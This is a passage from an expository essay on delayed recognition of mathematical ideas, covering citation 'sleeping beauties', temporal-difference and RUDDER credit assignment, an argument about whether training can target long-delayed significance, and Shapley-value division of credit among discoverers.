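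Category theory came into use in programming later still. In 1986 Mac Lane wrote that some people claimed it would be useful in computer science but that he was not yet convinced, according to a quotation from *The Mathematical Intelligencer* on the Category Theory Zulip, an online forum. Around 1990 the computer scientist Eugenio Moggi used a categorical structure called a monad to describe programs that do more than compute a value. Suppose one function takes an A and returns a B but may fail, and another takes a B and returns a C but may also fail. They can't be chained directly, because the second needs a B and might receive a failure. A monad supplies the rule for chaining them. The designers of the language Haskell adopted the idea in the 1990s, and it is now a standard tool in functional programming. In 1991 Joseph Goguen published general guidelines for using categories in computing.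 Baez (2006), in *A Categorical Manifesto*, offered that paper to a reader who had asked why computer scientists should be interested in category theory.

Forty-one years after the founding paper, one of its two authors still had doubts about an application that specialists were already pursuing. Someone who knows an idea better than anyone else can still misjudge how fruitful it will be in another field.

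### Distributions and quaternions

Other ideas won acceptance quickly. Physicists in the 1930s calculated freely with Paul Dirac's delta function, which is supposed to be zero everywhere except at one point but have total area 1. No ordinary function behaves like this. In 1945 Laurent Schwartz began to publish his theory of distributions, which gave the delta function a precise meaning. A distribution is a rule T that assigns a number T(φ) to every suitable smooth function φ, subject to some conditions. The delta distribution assigns φ(0). Schwartz defined the derivative of T as the rule that assigns −T(φ′), to match the result of integration by parts for ordinary functions.

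The step function is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x. Its derivative as a distribution assigns to each test function φ the integral from 0 to infinity of −φ′(x)dx. Since φ vanishes far from the origin, this equals φ(0). The derivative of the step function is therefore the delta function, as physicists had been saying.

Schwartz received a Fields Medal in 1950, five years after his first paper on distributions. By the mid-1950s, Bernard Malgrange and Leon Ehrenpreis had independently used distributions to prove a basic existence theorem for a whole class of differential equations. The theory's value showed quickly partly because people were already using calculations that worked in practice but lacked a justification. A judge in 1945 could test the theory on those calculations, whereas Lobachevsky's readers had nothing similar on which to test his work.

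This cannot be the whole explanation, because Sergei Sobolev had introduced closely related generalised functions in the mid-1930s, when Dirac's delta was already in use, and they attracted much less notice. Schwartz's version was more general, and he promoted it energetically. How long an idea takes to catch on seems to depend on how its author presents and promotes it as well as on its content.

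Quaternions have been valued less steadily. William Rowan Hamilton discovered them in 1843 while looking for a way to multiply points in space. A quaternion has the form a + bi + cj + dk, where i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1. Hamilton and his followers expected quaternions to become the language of physics, and this view was respectable for some decades. In the 1880s Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oliver Heaviside replaced them with the vectors that students learn today. In 1892 Lord Kelvin wrote in a letter that quaternions, though ingenious, had been an "unmixed evil" to everyone who had touched them.

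Quaternions came back into use with computers. Multiplying a point v in space by a quaternion q on the left and by the inverse of q on the right rotates the point. A quaternion has four numbers instead of the nine in a rotation matrix, and it makes it easy to move smoothly from one orientation to another. Ken Shoemake introduced the method to computer animators in 1985, and quaternions are now routine in graphics, robotics and spacecraft control.

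The fall was partly one of reputation. Much of the idea survived under another name, because the product of two quaternions u and v with no ordinary number part is −u·v + u×v, which combines the two vector products that Gibbs and Heaviside kept. Algebraists also never lost interest in quaternions. Even so, a reasonable judge in 1900 would have put their expected fruitfulness for practical calculation close to zero, because people working by hand had little need of them. A hindsight label, meaning a judgement of an idea's value made once its later history is known, would have differed in 1870, 1900 and 2000.

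### Survivorship bias

These ideas are all in the histories because they eventually succeeded. Generalizing from them risks survivorship bias, which here means treating ideas that succeeded as typical of all ideas. Most ideas that were neglected and never taken up again are missing from the record, as are most of those that contemporaries were right to dismiss.

Mathematicians' own habits make the filter stronger. *Constructing projective modules* (2024), which traces the origins of one modern theory, borrows the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness's distinction between "history", which covers what happened in the past, including false starts and missed opportunities, and "heritage", which explains how we got here and tends to make the route look direct. Most accounts of delayed recognition are heritage. Jean Dieudonné, a founding member of Bourbaki, included stillborn problems and those without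 issue in his classification of mathematical problems, alongside those that give rise to a method or belong to a fertile theory. But he had little to say about the first two kinds, and his survey lists the people who contributed to the successful theories.

Citation data give a rough sense of how many ideas the histories leave out. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) found 1,035,533 physics papers published from 1980 onwards that averaged at most one citation a year for their first ten years. Only 389 of them, or about one in 2,700, averaged at least five citations a year over the next ten. Forty-one reached ten a year, seven reached twenty, and none reached fifty. Of the 330,189 papers with no citations in their first decade, three reached five a year. The rates for chemistry and engineering were similar.

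These figures are for physics papers, and ten years is short compared with how long the work of Lobachevsky or Riemann was neglected, so the rate for mathematics could be quite different. The figures still show that neglect is weak evidence of hidden value, because an ignored paper picked at random would almost always stay ignored.

The other 1,035,144 papers were not necessarily worthless either. Some may have contained ideas that would have been fruitful if anybody had developed them, as Bessis suspects of the theorem he announced on his last slide. To find out how often early judges are wrong, one would need to count four outcomes: ideas praised early that lasted, ideas praised early that faded, ideas ignored at first that were later taken up, and ideas ignored that had nothing to offer. Almost all the famous stories are about ignored ideas that were later taken up, and citation data cannot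 distinguish ideas that had nothing to offer from good ones that nobody developed.

### Sleeping beauties

Researchers who study publications statistically call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little attention for years and then a great deal. Earlier definitions, such as van Raan's, relied on cut-offs. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) devised a score without cut-offs and applied it to 22 million papers from all fields.

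Write c(t) for the number of citations a paper receives in year t after publication, and suppose that the yearly number peaks in year m. Draw a straight line from the number in year 0 to the number in year m, and let L(t) be the height of the line in year t. The beauty coefficient B adds up the yearly gaps between the line and the actual citations, each divided by the citations received that year, or by 1 if there were none:

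B = the sum, from t = 0 to t = m, of (L(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t))

If a paper has 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 10 citations in years 0 to 5, the straight line from its first count to its peak rises by 2 a year. The gaps between the line and the counts are 0, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 0. Dividing each gap by that year's citations, with zeros counted as 1, gives 0, 2, 3, 5, 3 and 0, which add up to a B of 13. The paper "awakens" in the year when the gap is widest, here year 4. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 citations stays on the line and scores 0. Long sleeps raise the score greatly. A paper with no citations in years 0 to 49 and 50 citations in year 50 would score 1,225.

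The highest-scoring mathematics paper comes close to that figure. Ke and colleagues list these ten, in data that end in 2011:

| Author | Subject | Published | Awakened | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Random functions ("homogeneous chaos") | 1938 | 2001 | 1,215 |
| Leray | Motion of a viscous fluid | 1934 | 1995 | 1,060 |
| Pringsheim | Doubly infinite sequences | 1900 | 2005 | 851 |
| Jensen | Convex functions and averages | 1906 | 2006 | 765 |
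| Mann | Iteration using averages | 1953 | 2004 | 706 |
| Halpern | Fixed points of mappings | 1967 | 2004 | 670 |
| Haar | Systems of orthogonal functions | 1910 | 1988 | 669 |
| Weyl | Distribution of eigenvalues | 1912 | 2002 | 609 |
| Painlevé | Differential equations | 1902 | 1990 | 578 |
| Schmidt | Integral equations | 1907 | 1992 | 558 |

Several of these papers were never really neglected. Jensen's inequality has been in textbooks for most of a century, and Weyl's result is well established in analysis and physics. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the Navier–Stokes equations have generalised solutions, and specialists were building on his work by the 1950s. Norbert Wiener's paper showed how to write complicated random quantities as sums of polynomials in simpler ones. Probabilists developed this method in the 1940s and 1950s, and engineers took it up around 2001 to calculate how uncertainty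 in a model's inputs affects its output.

Ke and colleagues found that about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers across all fields received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. The coefficient therefore seems to pick out late applications better than late appreciation by mathematicians. Late applications count towards fruitfulness, so the list is more relevant here, as long as readers don't take the awakening date as the date when experts first recognised a paper's value.

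A second problem is the growth of the scientific literature. Petersen, Fortunato and colleagues (2013), in *Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers*, put this growth at about 5% a year over half a century in each discipline they studied. If a paper got one citation in its first year and then kept a constant share of a literature growing at that rate, its B would be about 100 after 70 years, enough to place it in the top 0.1% of all papers, and about 440 after 100 years. Such a paper was never neglected, and its score is high only because an exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. This could explain much of the scores of the oldest papers in the table, though probably not Wiener's or Leray's. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between papers of different ages may be unreliable.

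In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that chance can produce sleeping beauties. In their model, an author picks a few recent papers at random, cites them, and copies some of their references. An old paper is cited only as long as authors keep copying references to it, but occasionally, by chance, enough of them copy a nearly forgotten paper to revive it. Part of the evidence that authors copy most of their citations is that misprints spread from one reference list to another. But the model matched the real data well only when Simkin and Roychowdhury allowed some papers to be inherently more citable than others. Ke and colleagues tried two random models on physics papers, and neither produced scores close to those observed. When they reshuffled the citations, the highest B was about 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data. Chance probably explains some of the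 mild cases but few of the extreme ones.

Ke and colleagues also found that papers' scores for delayed recognition form a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Most papers score near the bottom, and mathematics is among the fields that contribute the most papers to the top. Delayed recognition is unusual, but it is not limited to a handful of freak cases.

### How old mathematicians' citations are

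The typical case is better described by a journal's cited half-life, which is the median age of its articles cited in a given year. Davis and Cochran (2015), in *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature*, analysed 13,455 journals with data from 1997 to 2013. The average, weighted towards larger journals, was 9.9 years for mathematics and 6.5 years for all journals. The true figure for mathematics is probably higher, because the database reports any half-life above ten years as "more than 10", and Davis and Cochran counted these as 11. The mathematics figure was rising by only 0.03 years annually. The recent surge of AI-written proofs could well lower it, since many new papers citing one another would reduce the median age even if nobody recognised good ideas any sooner.

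*Citation Statistics* (Adler, Ewing and Taylor, 2009), a report for the International Mathematical Union, draws on more than 3 million references. About half were to work from the previous ten years, a quarter to work from the decade before, and an eighth to work from the decade before that, leaving roughly one in eight for work more than thirty years old. Around 90% of citations fell outside the two-year window used to calculate the impact factor, the best-known measure of journals.

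Mathematics papers get so few early citations that it is hard to tell them apart by citation count. Adler and colleagues compared two journals of the American Mathematical Society, the *Transactions*, which publishes longer and usually more substantial papers, and the *Proceedings*, which publishes short ones. *Transactions* papers from 2000 to 2004 averaged 0.85 citations in 2005, about twice as many as *Proceedings* papers. But a randomly chosen *Proceedings* paper has at least as many citations as a randomly chosen *Transactions* paper 62% of the time, mainly because so many papers in both journals have none. Early citations are more informative about whole journals, since averages over two years and over ten rank the leading mathematics journals in roughly the same order.

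A long half-life could mean that people are slow to recognize the value of mathematical papers, but it could equally mean that they recognize it promptly and keep using the papers. There is evidence for both. Galiani and Gálvez, writing for VoxEU, followed about 60,000 articles from twelve disciplines and found that citations in mathematics peak later than in physics or medicine and then decline gradually. Petersen and colleagues studied the work of highly cited scientists, including 50 pure mathematicians, and found that citations typically peak within about five years. Mathematics differed in its slow decline, with some papers taking more than forty years to fall to half their peak rate, compared with about ten for the most cited work in cell biology. These scientists were already famous, or soon would be, so one would expect their papers to find readers quickly. On balance, mathematics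 papers seem somewhat slower to gain attention, but much of the difference in half-life comes from how long they remain useful.

### What citations leave out

Citations are a form of recognition, but only some acknowledge a real debt. Adler and colleagues report that most just point the reader to a convenient explanation, as mathematicians' own experience suggests. The choice of which paper to cite then depends on things like how famous its author is or how easy it is to find. Nearly 30% of the references in their database are to books, so much of the credit for an idea goes to whoever wrote the standard textbook.

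The most successful ideas pose a further problem, because people stop citing an idea's source once the idea is part of everyone's education. Davis and Cochran recount that the sociologist Robert Merton described this in 1949 and that it later became known as "obliteration by incorporation". Few mathematicians who use a functor cite Eilenberg and Mac Lane, and a programmer who uses a monad may never have heard of them. Jensen's 1906 paper could appear on a list of sleeping beauties because generations had used his inequality without citing the paper.

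Citations are likely to understate the value of the most fundamental ideas by the largest amount. Mathematicians stop citing the source of a definition once everybody knows it, but they keep citing a specialised technique because readers need to know where to find it. This matters for any model that learns from citation counts.

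## Assigning credit across time

When a mathematical idea proves valuable, a system that learns from that success has to connect it to work someone did decades earlier. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in game-playing programs. A program may make forty moves in a chess game it wins, and the result doesn't show which of them were responsible. AI researchers have called this the credit-assignment problem since the early 1960s. Giving every move equal credit would work only if the moves contributed more or less independently, which they don't in chess.

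Credit assignment has two parts. Temporal credit assignment means deciding which earlier action a later reward should strengthen, and structural credit assignment means dividing the credit for one success among the contributions that produced it. The temporal part would be hard even if one mathematician had done all the work.

### Learning from the next prediction

A system can start to learn before the outcome arrives by comparing its successive predictions. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) explains this with a weather forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. A temporal-difference method compares each forecast with the next day's forecast, rather than waiting until Saturday to compare them all with the weather. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method immediately raises its estimate for days like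 Monday.

In reinforcement learning, the quantity to predict is the return, a weighted sum of all future rewards:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + ⋯

Here t counts the agent's steps, and R(t+1) is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much weight a reward keeps for each further step of delay. A value function V estimates the return to expect from each state s. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′ and receives a reward R, a temporal-difference method updates the estimate:

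new V(s) = V(s) + α × (R + γV(s′) − V(s))

The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in brackets is the difference between two estimates of the same return, one made after the step and one made before it.

If the difference is positive, the step turned out better than predicted, and training can strengthen the action immediately, even if R is zero. This is how a chess program can learn that winning the queen is good without waiting for checkmate. A good value function for mathematics would similarly let a training run reward a definition on the day a system proposed it. Barkeshli and colleagues describe automated discovery in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state includes the statements, proofs and definitions known so far, an action adds or removes some of them, and the agent's objective is to maximise its expected discounted reward.

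Learning still has to draw on real outcomes at some point. The earliest temporal-difference method Sutton knows of is in a checkers program Arthur Samuel described in 1959. The program adjusted its evaluation of each position to match its evaluation of the next, but nothing in the procedure tied its evaluation of the last position to who had won. A function that gives every position the same score would make these evaluations match perfectly, but it would be useless. Samuel did see the program get worse during long sessions of play against itself.

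### A definition with a late payoff

Suppose an idea's history has four stages: a definition, a first theorem that uses it, its use in another field, and an application. The only reward is 100, which comes after the application. Let γ = 1 (no discounting) and α = 0.5, and start all the values at 0. The learner updates the stages one at a time, in order.

On the first pass, the value of the definition moves towards the value of the first theorem, which is still 0, so nothing changes. The next two stages stay at 0 for the same reason. Only the application, which comes directly before the reward, moves halfway to 100. On the second pass, the use in another field moves halfway towards the application's 50. The values after each pass are:

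| Pass | Definition | First theorem | Use in another field | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 0 | 12.5 | 50 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 31.25 | 68.75 | 93.75 |

Credit moves back one stage per pass, so the definition gets its first credit on the fourth pass. Its value takes twelve passes to rise above 90. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves the general rule that the k-th stage from the end gets its first update on pass k at the earliest, and that this update equals the reward multiplied by αᵏ. With fifty stages and the same learning rate, the definition's first update would be less than a trillionth of the reward.

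Sutton's paper also contains a partial remedy, now called an eligibility trace. Each new difference adjusts the earlier stages too, with the adjustment multiplied by a factor λ for each stage further back. If λ is 0.9, a stage fifty places back receives about 0.5% of the adjustment. Setting λ to 1 gives every earlier stage the full adjustment, but the method then learns only from final outcomes, which are much noisier than the next prediction.

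A chess program can make many passes because it can play millions of games, but mathematics has only one history. Eilenberg and Mac Lane introduced categories once, so a simple learner that followed events as they happened would have completed one pass by now. As in the first row of the table, it would have learned something about applications and nothing about definitions.

### What replaying the record can add

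A program can read the same history many times. Sutton points out that each repetition carries the change one stage further back, and that a learner with a stored database can do even better by working backwards from the outcome. In the example, a single backward sweep gives the application 50, the use in another field 25, the first theorem 12.5 and the definition 6.25. The slow movement of credit is therefore a nuisance for a system that learns as events happen, but no great obstacle for one that learns from records.

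But replay cannot supply new outcomes. Sutton proves that, under certain conditions, a simple temporal-difference method trained repeatedly on the same data converges to the predictions that would be right if the recorded frequencies were the true ones. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, the estimate stays at 7/10 however many times those tosses are replayed. If the only record is the successful history above, all four values converge to 100, and the learner would treat every new definition as certain to lead to an application. To learn otherwise, it needs records of definitions that led nowhere, which histories of mathematics tend to leave out.

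Temporal-difference learning gets more out of existing records because it can combine pieces of different histories. Sutton imagines a game position that has led to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and then happens to win. Learning from the outcome alone would rate the new position as a winner. A temporal-difference method rates it as poor because it led to a position that usually loses.

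The same reasoning could help with recent mathematics. If another field has just taken up a definition from 2015, a model could estimate the definition's prospects from what happened to older ideas after another field took them up. It wouldn't need to follow any one idea for fifty years. Sutton tested the principle on a simple random walk, where the learner had to predict at which end the walk would stop. Across 100 training sets of only ten walks each, the temporal-difference methods made better predictions than the method that learned from final outcomes.

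This works only if the description of each stage includes everything relevant to what comes next. Sutton's counterexample is a bad position that always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the new position. Similarly, one definition might spread to another field because it solves a problem there, and another because it is fashionable. A model that recorded only that they had spread would value both equally.

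### Discounting

Discounting can lead to the neglect of distant successes, but this is easy to fix because the designer chooses the discount factor, γ. At γ = 0.95 a year, a success fifty years away keeps 0.95⁵⁰ of its weight, or about 8%. At 0.99 it keeps about 61%, and at 1 it keeps all of it. The designer also has to check what counts as a step, since a factor of 0.99 for each action, instead of each year, leaves only 0.004% after a thousand actions.

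Changing the discount factor γ cannot make a reward arrive sooner. Suppose a system proposes a definition in 2026, its training ends in 2027, and the first application appears in 2076. The reward comes too late to affect training, whether γ would have given it a weight of 8% or 100%.

Delay can cause trouble even when the reward arrives in time and is not discounted. Arjona-Medina and colleagues used γ = 1 in all their experiments. In one, an agent on a grid can run away from a time bomb or first defuse it. Each step towards the bomb carries a small penalty, and the large reward for having visited it comes only at the end, and only half the time. Going to the bomb is the better choice on average. As the delay increased, a standard temporal-difference method fell further behind the new method, RUDDER, and the gap seemed to grow exponentially.

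### Noise, small samples and a changing subject

The main alternative to temporal-difference learning is the Monte Carlo method, which waits for each episode to end and averages the total rewards. This credits the first step directly, but the estimate also includes the effects of every chance event in between. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the variance of the return at any step is the variance that the step itself introduces plus the expected variance of everything after it. Without discounting, later variance counts in full, however distant it is. A chance event late in the sequence disturbs the estimates for all the earlier states that could have led to it, and the number of such states at first grows exponentially with the delay.

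The longer a definition's value takes to show, the more definitions we need to compare to detect it. Suppose, for illustration, that good definitions are worth 5 points more than ordinary ones on average, and that each decade adds independent random variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. For the difference to be twice its standard error, we need about 8 definitions of each kind if the value shows after one decade, and about 40 if it shows after five. The real noise could be much larger. The later value of category theory, for example, depended partly on Grothendieck's interest in it and on what the designers of a programming language happened to need.

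RUDDER reduces the problem by moving some of the reward to earlier steps. A neural network learns from finished episodes to predict the final return at every step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward. Suppose a definition has a 5% chance of leading to an application when it appears, a 10% chance after the first theorem, and a 40% chance after another field takes it up. If the application arrives, the payoff of 100 splits into rewards of 5, 5, 30 and 60. The total stays the same, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best strategy also stays the same.

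With perfect predictions, the definition's share would equal the fruitfulness expected of it on the day it appeared. A definition that had the same prospects but led nowhere would also receive 5, and the loss would be assigned to later steps. This seems a sensible way to treat luck, and it would let a learner reward good judgement even when a good bet fails.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on 52 Atari games by adding it to a standard learning method. The combination learned faster than the standard method alone on 32 games and reached higher final scores on 29. The gains were clearest in games with long delays. In Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball. But its network can learn its predictions only from completed episodes. It also has problems with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards. *Episodic Return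 Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods that divide the final return differently, including one that gives each step an equal share, but these also need a final return to divide.

A program can play as many complete games as its computing power allows, but the history of mathematics contains a limited number of well-documented ideas, and many of their successes are connected. Adjoint functors, Grothendieck's algebraic geometry and monads in programming are all evidence for the value of category theory, but they are not three independent tests of whether abstract definitions prove fruitful. Suppose 5 out of 100 recorded ideas proved very fruitful. If the ideas are independent, the standard error on that 5% is about 2 percentage points. If they fall into 20 groups that succeed or fail together, the standard error is about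 5 points, as large as the estimate itself.

The mathematical community also changes before a result's value becomes clear. Barkeshli and colleagues note that what people find interesting shifts with social dynamics and with feedback from science and engineering, and that these influences may take longer to reach machines. An outcome from 1970 shows what was fruitful for people who worked with pen and paper. New tools can reverse that judgment, as the example of quaternions showed.

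Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on changing streams of pictures whose correct labels arrived late. On one dataset, where the task was to identify where a photograph was taken, a delay of 100 steps cut accuracy from 20.2% to 11.7%. The first ten steps of delay caused about half of the loss. Extra computing recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With the same amount of computing, none of the twelve methods the researchers tried for using the newer, unlabelled pictures did better than ignoring those pictures.

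Retraining on the old labelled pictures that most resembled the newest ones did help, and in some settings it closed the gap. Mathematics is very different from photographs, but a similar remedy would be to give more weight to past episodes that resemble the present. However, no earlier period looks much like late 2026, when AI systems can settle hundreds of open problems in a few months.

### The argument in five premises

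These difficulties support a more general argument that no training process can aim at long-delayed significance:

1. Much of the significance of mathematical ideas shows only after decades.
2. Training must use signals that are available within months or a few years.
3. No such signal predicts the later value well enough.
4. A signal that does predict the later value stops doing so once a system optimises for it.
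5. Nobody can shorten the delay.

Therefore, training cannot target long-delayed significance.

Together, premises 3 and 4 mean that anyone who hopes to train on an early substitute for later value has to show both that some early signal predicts that value and that the signal keeps predicting it under optimisation. Premise 5 rules out the alternative of making the later value show sooner.

What counts as "well enough" in premise 3 depends on how the signal is used. A signal slightly better than chance might help an editor decide which of a million new theorems to look at first. But it could be far too weak to be the only reward in a long training run, because any systematic error in it would shape everything the system later produced.

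The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because the word in premise 1 is "much", not "all". Schwartz's distributions, for example, proved useful within about a decade. Even if the argument is sound, training could reward ideas whose value shows that quickly. It would then probably favour definitions that solve a problem people already have over those whose main uses nobody has thought of yet, as was once the case with hyperbolic geometry.

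### Does training have to rely on recent evidence?

Premise 2 is hard to dispute as a claim about a system's own discoveries. AI companies replace their models within months, and no one will keep a training run open for fifty years. However, a company could give each discovery a provisional score at once and correct it as the discovery's value became clearer, so that later models learned from the corrected scores. An archive of these scores would be inexpensive to keep, and after fifty years it would hold many of the labels that are missing today. The premise therefore describes a practical limit on training in the 2020s and does not show that learning from such long delays is impossible in principle.

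However, the evidence used in training does not all have to be recent. The value of hyperbolic geometry, quaternions and category theory has already had decades to show. A developer could collect thousands of ideas from, say, 1850 to 1970, record what a reader could have known about each when it appeared, and label each in hindsight. The developer could then train a value model to predict the label from the early record. The finished model could score a new definition in seconds. Sutton's point about working backwards through a stored database supports the mechanics of this method, although it concerned prediction in general, not research.

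This seems to be a good reply to premise 2, but it doesn't defeat the whole argument. The model's score is itself a near-term signal, so premises 3 and 4 apply to it. Only testing can show whether the score predicts later value. A fair test would include forgotten ideas as well as famous ones, and would use a model whose training data doesn't reveal which ideas succeeded. A language model trained on modern textbooks has already been given the information that categories succeeded, so it could rate ideas from 1945 very accurately and still be no use for judging a definition from last week.

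A developer could also get an early signal by asking people to judge each step. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner discusses a training method that gives the agent two rewards at each step. One is mostly for outcomes, and is often zero for an intermediate step because the outcome hasn't happened yet. The other is for approval, and mainly reflects a judgement of the step's long-term impact. In mathematics, an expert might rate the prospects of each new definition, and training could use that rating immediately.

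This kind of approval fully satisfies premise 2, but the result can only be as good as the expert's foresight. Even Mac Lane was slow to see the use of categories in computer science. Lindner also says the method does not prevent all bad behaviour, because the agent still has an incentive to seek approval within a single step.

A value model trained on past centuries would also depend on human judgement, because the historical record contains no scores. It shows that monads and Haskell came after Eilenberg and Mac Lane's 1945 paper on categories. Someone would still have to decide how much of Haskell's success to credit to them and how much to Moggi and the designers of the language, and the model would learn whatever answer its developers put in the labels.

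## Dividing credit among contributors

Structural credit assignment is the problem of deciding who earned a reward that has already arrived. At least three rules can be used. Credit by logical dependence goes to whatever the final result uses. Counterfactual credit equals what would have been missing without a contribution. The Shapley value is the difference a contributor makes, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

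### Two discoverers and a builder

Suppose Ann and Ben independently find the same idea, and Cal builds something valuable on it. Cal needs the idea but could get it from either of them. If Cal's result is worth 1, a group produces a value of 1 if it includes Cal and at least one discoverer, and 0 otherwise.

Credit assigned by logical dependence follows the written record. If Cal read only Ann's paper, the record links Cal's work to Ann's, and an equal split gives Cal and Ann half each and Ben nothing. If Cal had read Ben's paper instead, Ann would get nothing for the same work.

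Counterfactual credit is equally harsh on Ann and Ben. Each gets 0, because without either one, Cal would have used the other's paper. Cal gets 1, because there would be no success without Cal. The essay *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz. Each would have invented calculus without the other, so by this rule neither gets any credit. The rule can also give too much credit. If two people are indispensable, each gets the full value, and the credit adds up to twice the value of the success.

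To find the Shapley value, we imagine the contributors arriving one at a time and credit each with the value that their arrival adds. There are six possible orders:

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival completes the success |
|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | Cal |
| Ann, Cal, Ben | Cal |
| Ben, Ann, Cal | Cal |
| Ben, Cal, Ann | Cal |
| Cal, Ann, Ben | Ann |
| Cal, Ben, Ann | Ben |

Cal completes the success in four of the six orders and gets two-thirds of the credit, while Ann and Ben get one-sixth each. With n discoverers, the builder fails to complete the success only when arriving first, so the builder's share is n/(n+1) and the discoverers split the rest. The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, anyone who never adds anything gets nothing, and a contributor's shares in two separate successes add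 together.

*Shapley values* also defends the rule by the incentives it creates. Suppose twenty people can either do solo projects worth 10 each or work together on a project worth 100 that needs all of them. Under counterfactual credit, each person would get 100 for the joint project, so they all join it and produce 100 instead of the 200 they would have produced alone. Under the Shapley value, each would get only 5 for the joint project, so they work alone.

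But Shapley credit can also encourage wasted work. Suppose Cal's success is worth 60 and Ann is certain to find the idea. Under Shapley credit, Ben gets 10 for finding it too, although this adds nothing, and only 8 for a separate project. Counterfactual credit gives him 0 for the duplicate and 8 for the separate project, so it favors the useful work. However, if Ann is not certain to find the idea, she and Ben may each leave it to the other. These incentives would matter to a developer training many AI agents at once, because agents rewarded with Shapley shares might duplicate work that others were already sure to complete.

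### Bolyai, Lobachevsky and Riemann

The history of non-Euclidean geometry is a poor fit for a model that gives Bolyai and Lobachevsky a sixth of the credit each as the two discoverers and Riemann two-thirds as the builder.

Riemann does not seem to have needed Bolyai or Lobachevsky, since his lecture built on Gauss. If he would have given the same lecture without them, they add nothing to it, whatever order the contributors arrive in. Both counterfactual credit and the Shapley value then give them zero for what followed from the lecture, including general relativity. They would still share the credit for the successes of hyperbolic geometry itself with others who developed it, such as Beltrami and Poincaré.

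Gauss had more than one role. His private results make him a third discoverer, and counting him as one would raise the builder's share to three-quarters and cut each discoverer's to one-twelfth. But nobody could build on results he kept to himself, so his share depends on whether he would have published if the other two discoverers had not. He also contributed to Riemann's work and, through his letters, to the reputation of the other two.

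The shares also depend on how we group the contributors. Suppose general relativity needed Gauss's theory of surfaces, Riemann's lecture, the later methods of calculation and Einstein. If all four were indispensable, each gets a quarter. If we instead replace the later methods with Christoffel, Ricci, Levi-Civita and Grossmann, counted separately, there are seven contributors and Riemann's share falls to a seventh. *Shapley values* describes a similar case in which a charity sends reminders for a government's vaccination programme. Treating the government as ten agencies cuts the charity's credit from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000.

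For a value model, it seems best to treat the idea as a single contributor. The model has to learn which ideas were fruitful, and hyperbolic geometry was equally fruitful whoever found it. In the simple example, the idea and Cal's work then each get half the credit, whereas Ann and Ben together got only a third when they were counted separately. How to divide the idea's half between Ann and Ben matters for awarding prizes or rewarding separate agents, but not for judging the idea.

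### Discoveries that someone else would have made

So far the example has left out time. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a discovery as an act that makes information arrive earlier, so its value is that of having the information sooner, not that of the information itself. The blog post *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) quotes the passage at length. Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. He allows that a small gain in time can matter a great deal if people use the solution at once, or if it supports further work that is both important and urgent. He also proposes that some of the best minds leave the eternal questions to more capable successors. For problem solving, this looks more reasonable now than it did in 2014. If AI would otherwise have settled a conjecture in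 2026, a mathematician who settled it in 2016 brought the answer forward by ten years.

*Superintelligence odds and ends V* broadly supports Bostrom but raises a difficulty. Two teams announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a formula from probability theory, on the same day. Suppose that the second proof has no extra value, and that without either team the proof would have taken another ten years. Neither team alone brought the result forward, since the other had it that day, so on Bostrom's view each team's work was worthless, even though together they saved ten years.

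The Shapley value removes the paradox by giving each team five years. It also works when the dates differ. Lobachevsky published about two years before Bolyai. Suppose, for illustration, that without them someone else would have published hyperbolic geometry twenty years after Lobachevsky. Counterfactual credit gives Lobachevsky two years and Bolyai none. The Shapley value averages what each man adds over the two orders in which they can be counted. If Lobachevsky is counted first, he adds 20 years and Bolyai adds 0. If Bolyai is counted first, he adds 18 and Lobachevsky adds 2. On average, Lobachevsky gets 11 years and Bolyai gets 9. On Bostrom's view, most of those years were worth little because hardly anyone was using the geometry.

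A commenter on the post objects that people rarely know when they will need a result. PageRank, Google's early method of ranking web pages, relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was about a century old. The commenter thinks that finding the theorem fifty years later would have made no difference, but finding it two hundred years later would have. This is a strong objection to planning research by Bostrom's rule, but a weaker one to hindsight labels, because by then the date of first use is known. We still don't know when somebody else would have found the idea. The commenter also points out that the decisive step in such cases was to ask an interesting new question, not to solve an existing problem. It is harder to guess when someone else would have asked a new question than when they would have solved an existing problem.

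The best evidence that others would have made a discovery is multiple discovery, in which people find the same thing independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, cites a list of about 150 cases that two sociologists compiled in 1922. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton had already proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that the discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. The claim is hard to test, because once someone publishes a discovery, other people usually stop looking for it. It does seem to apply to at least some definitions, such as Bessis's Definition 9.3, which had a forerunner in another field.

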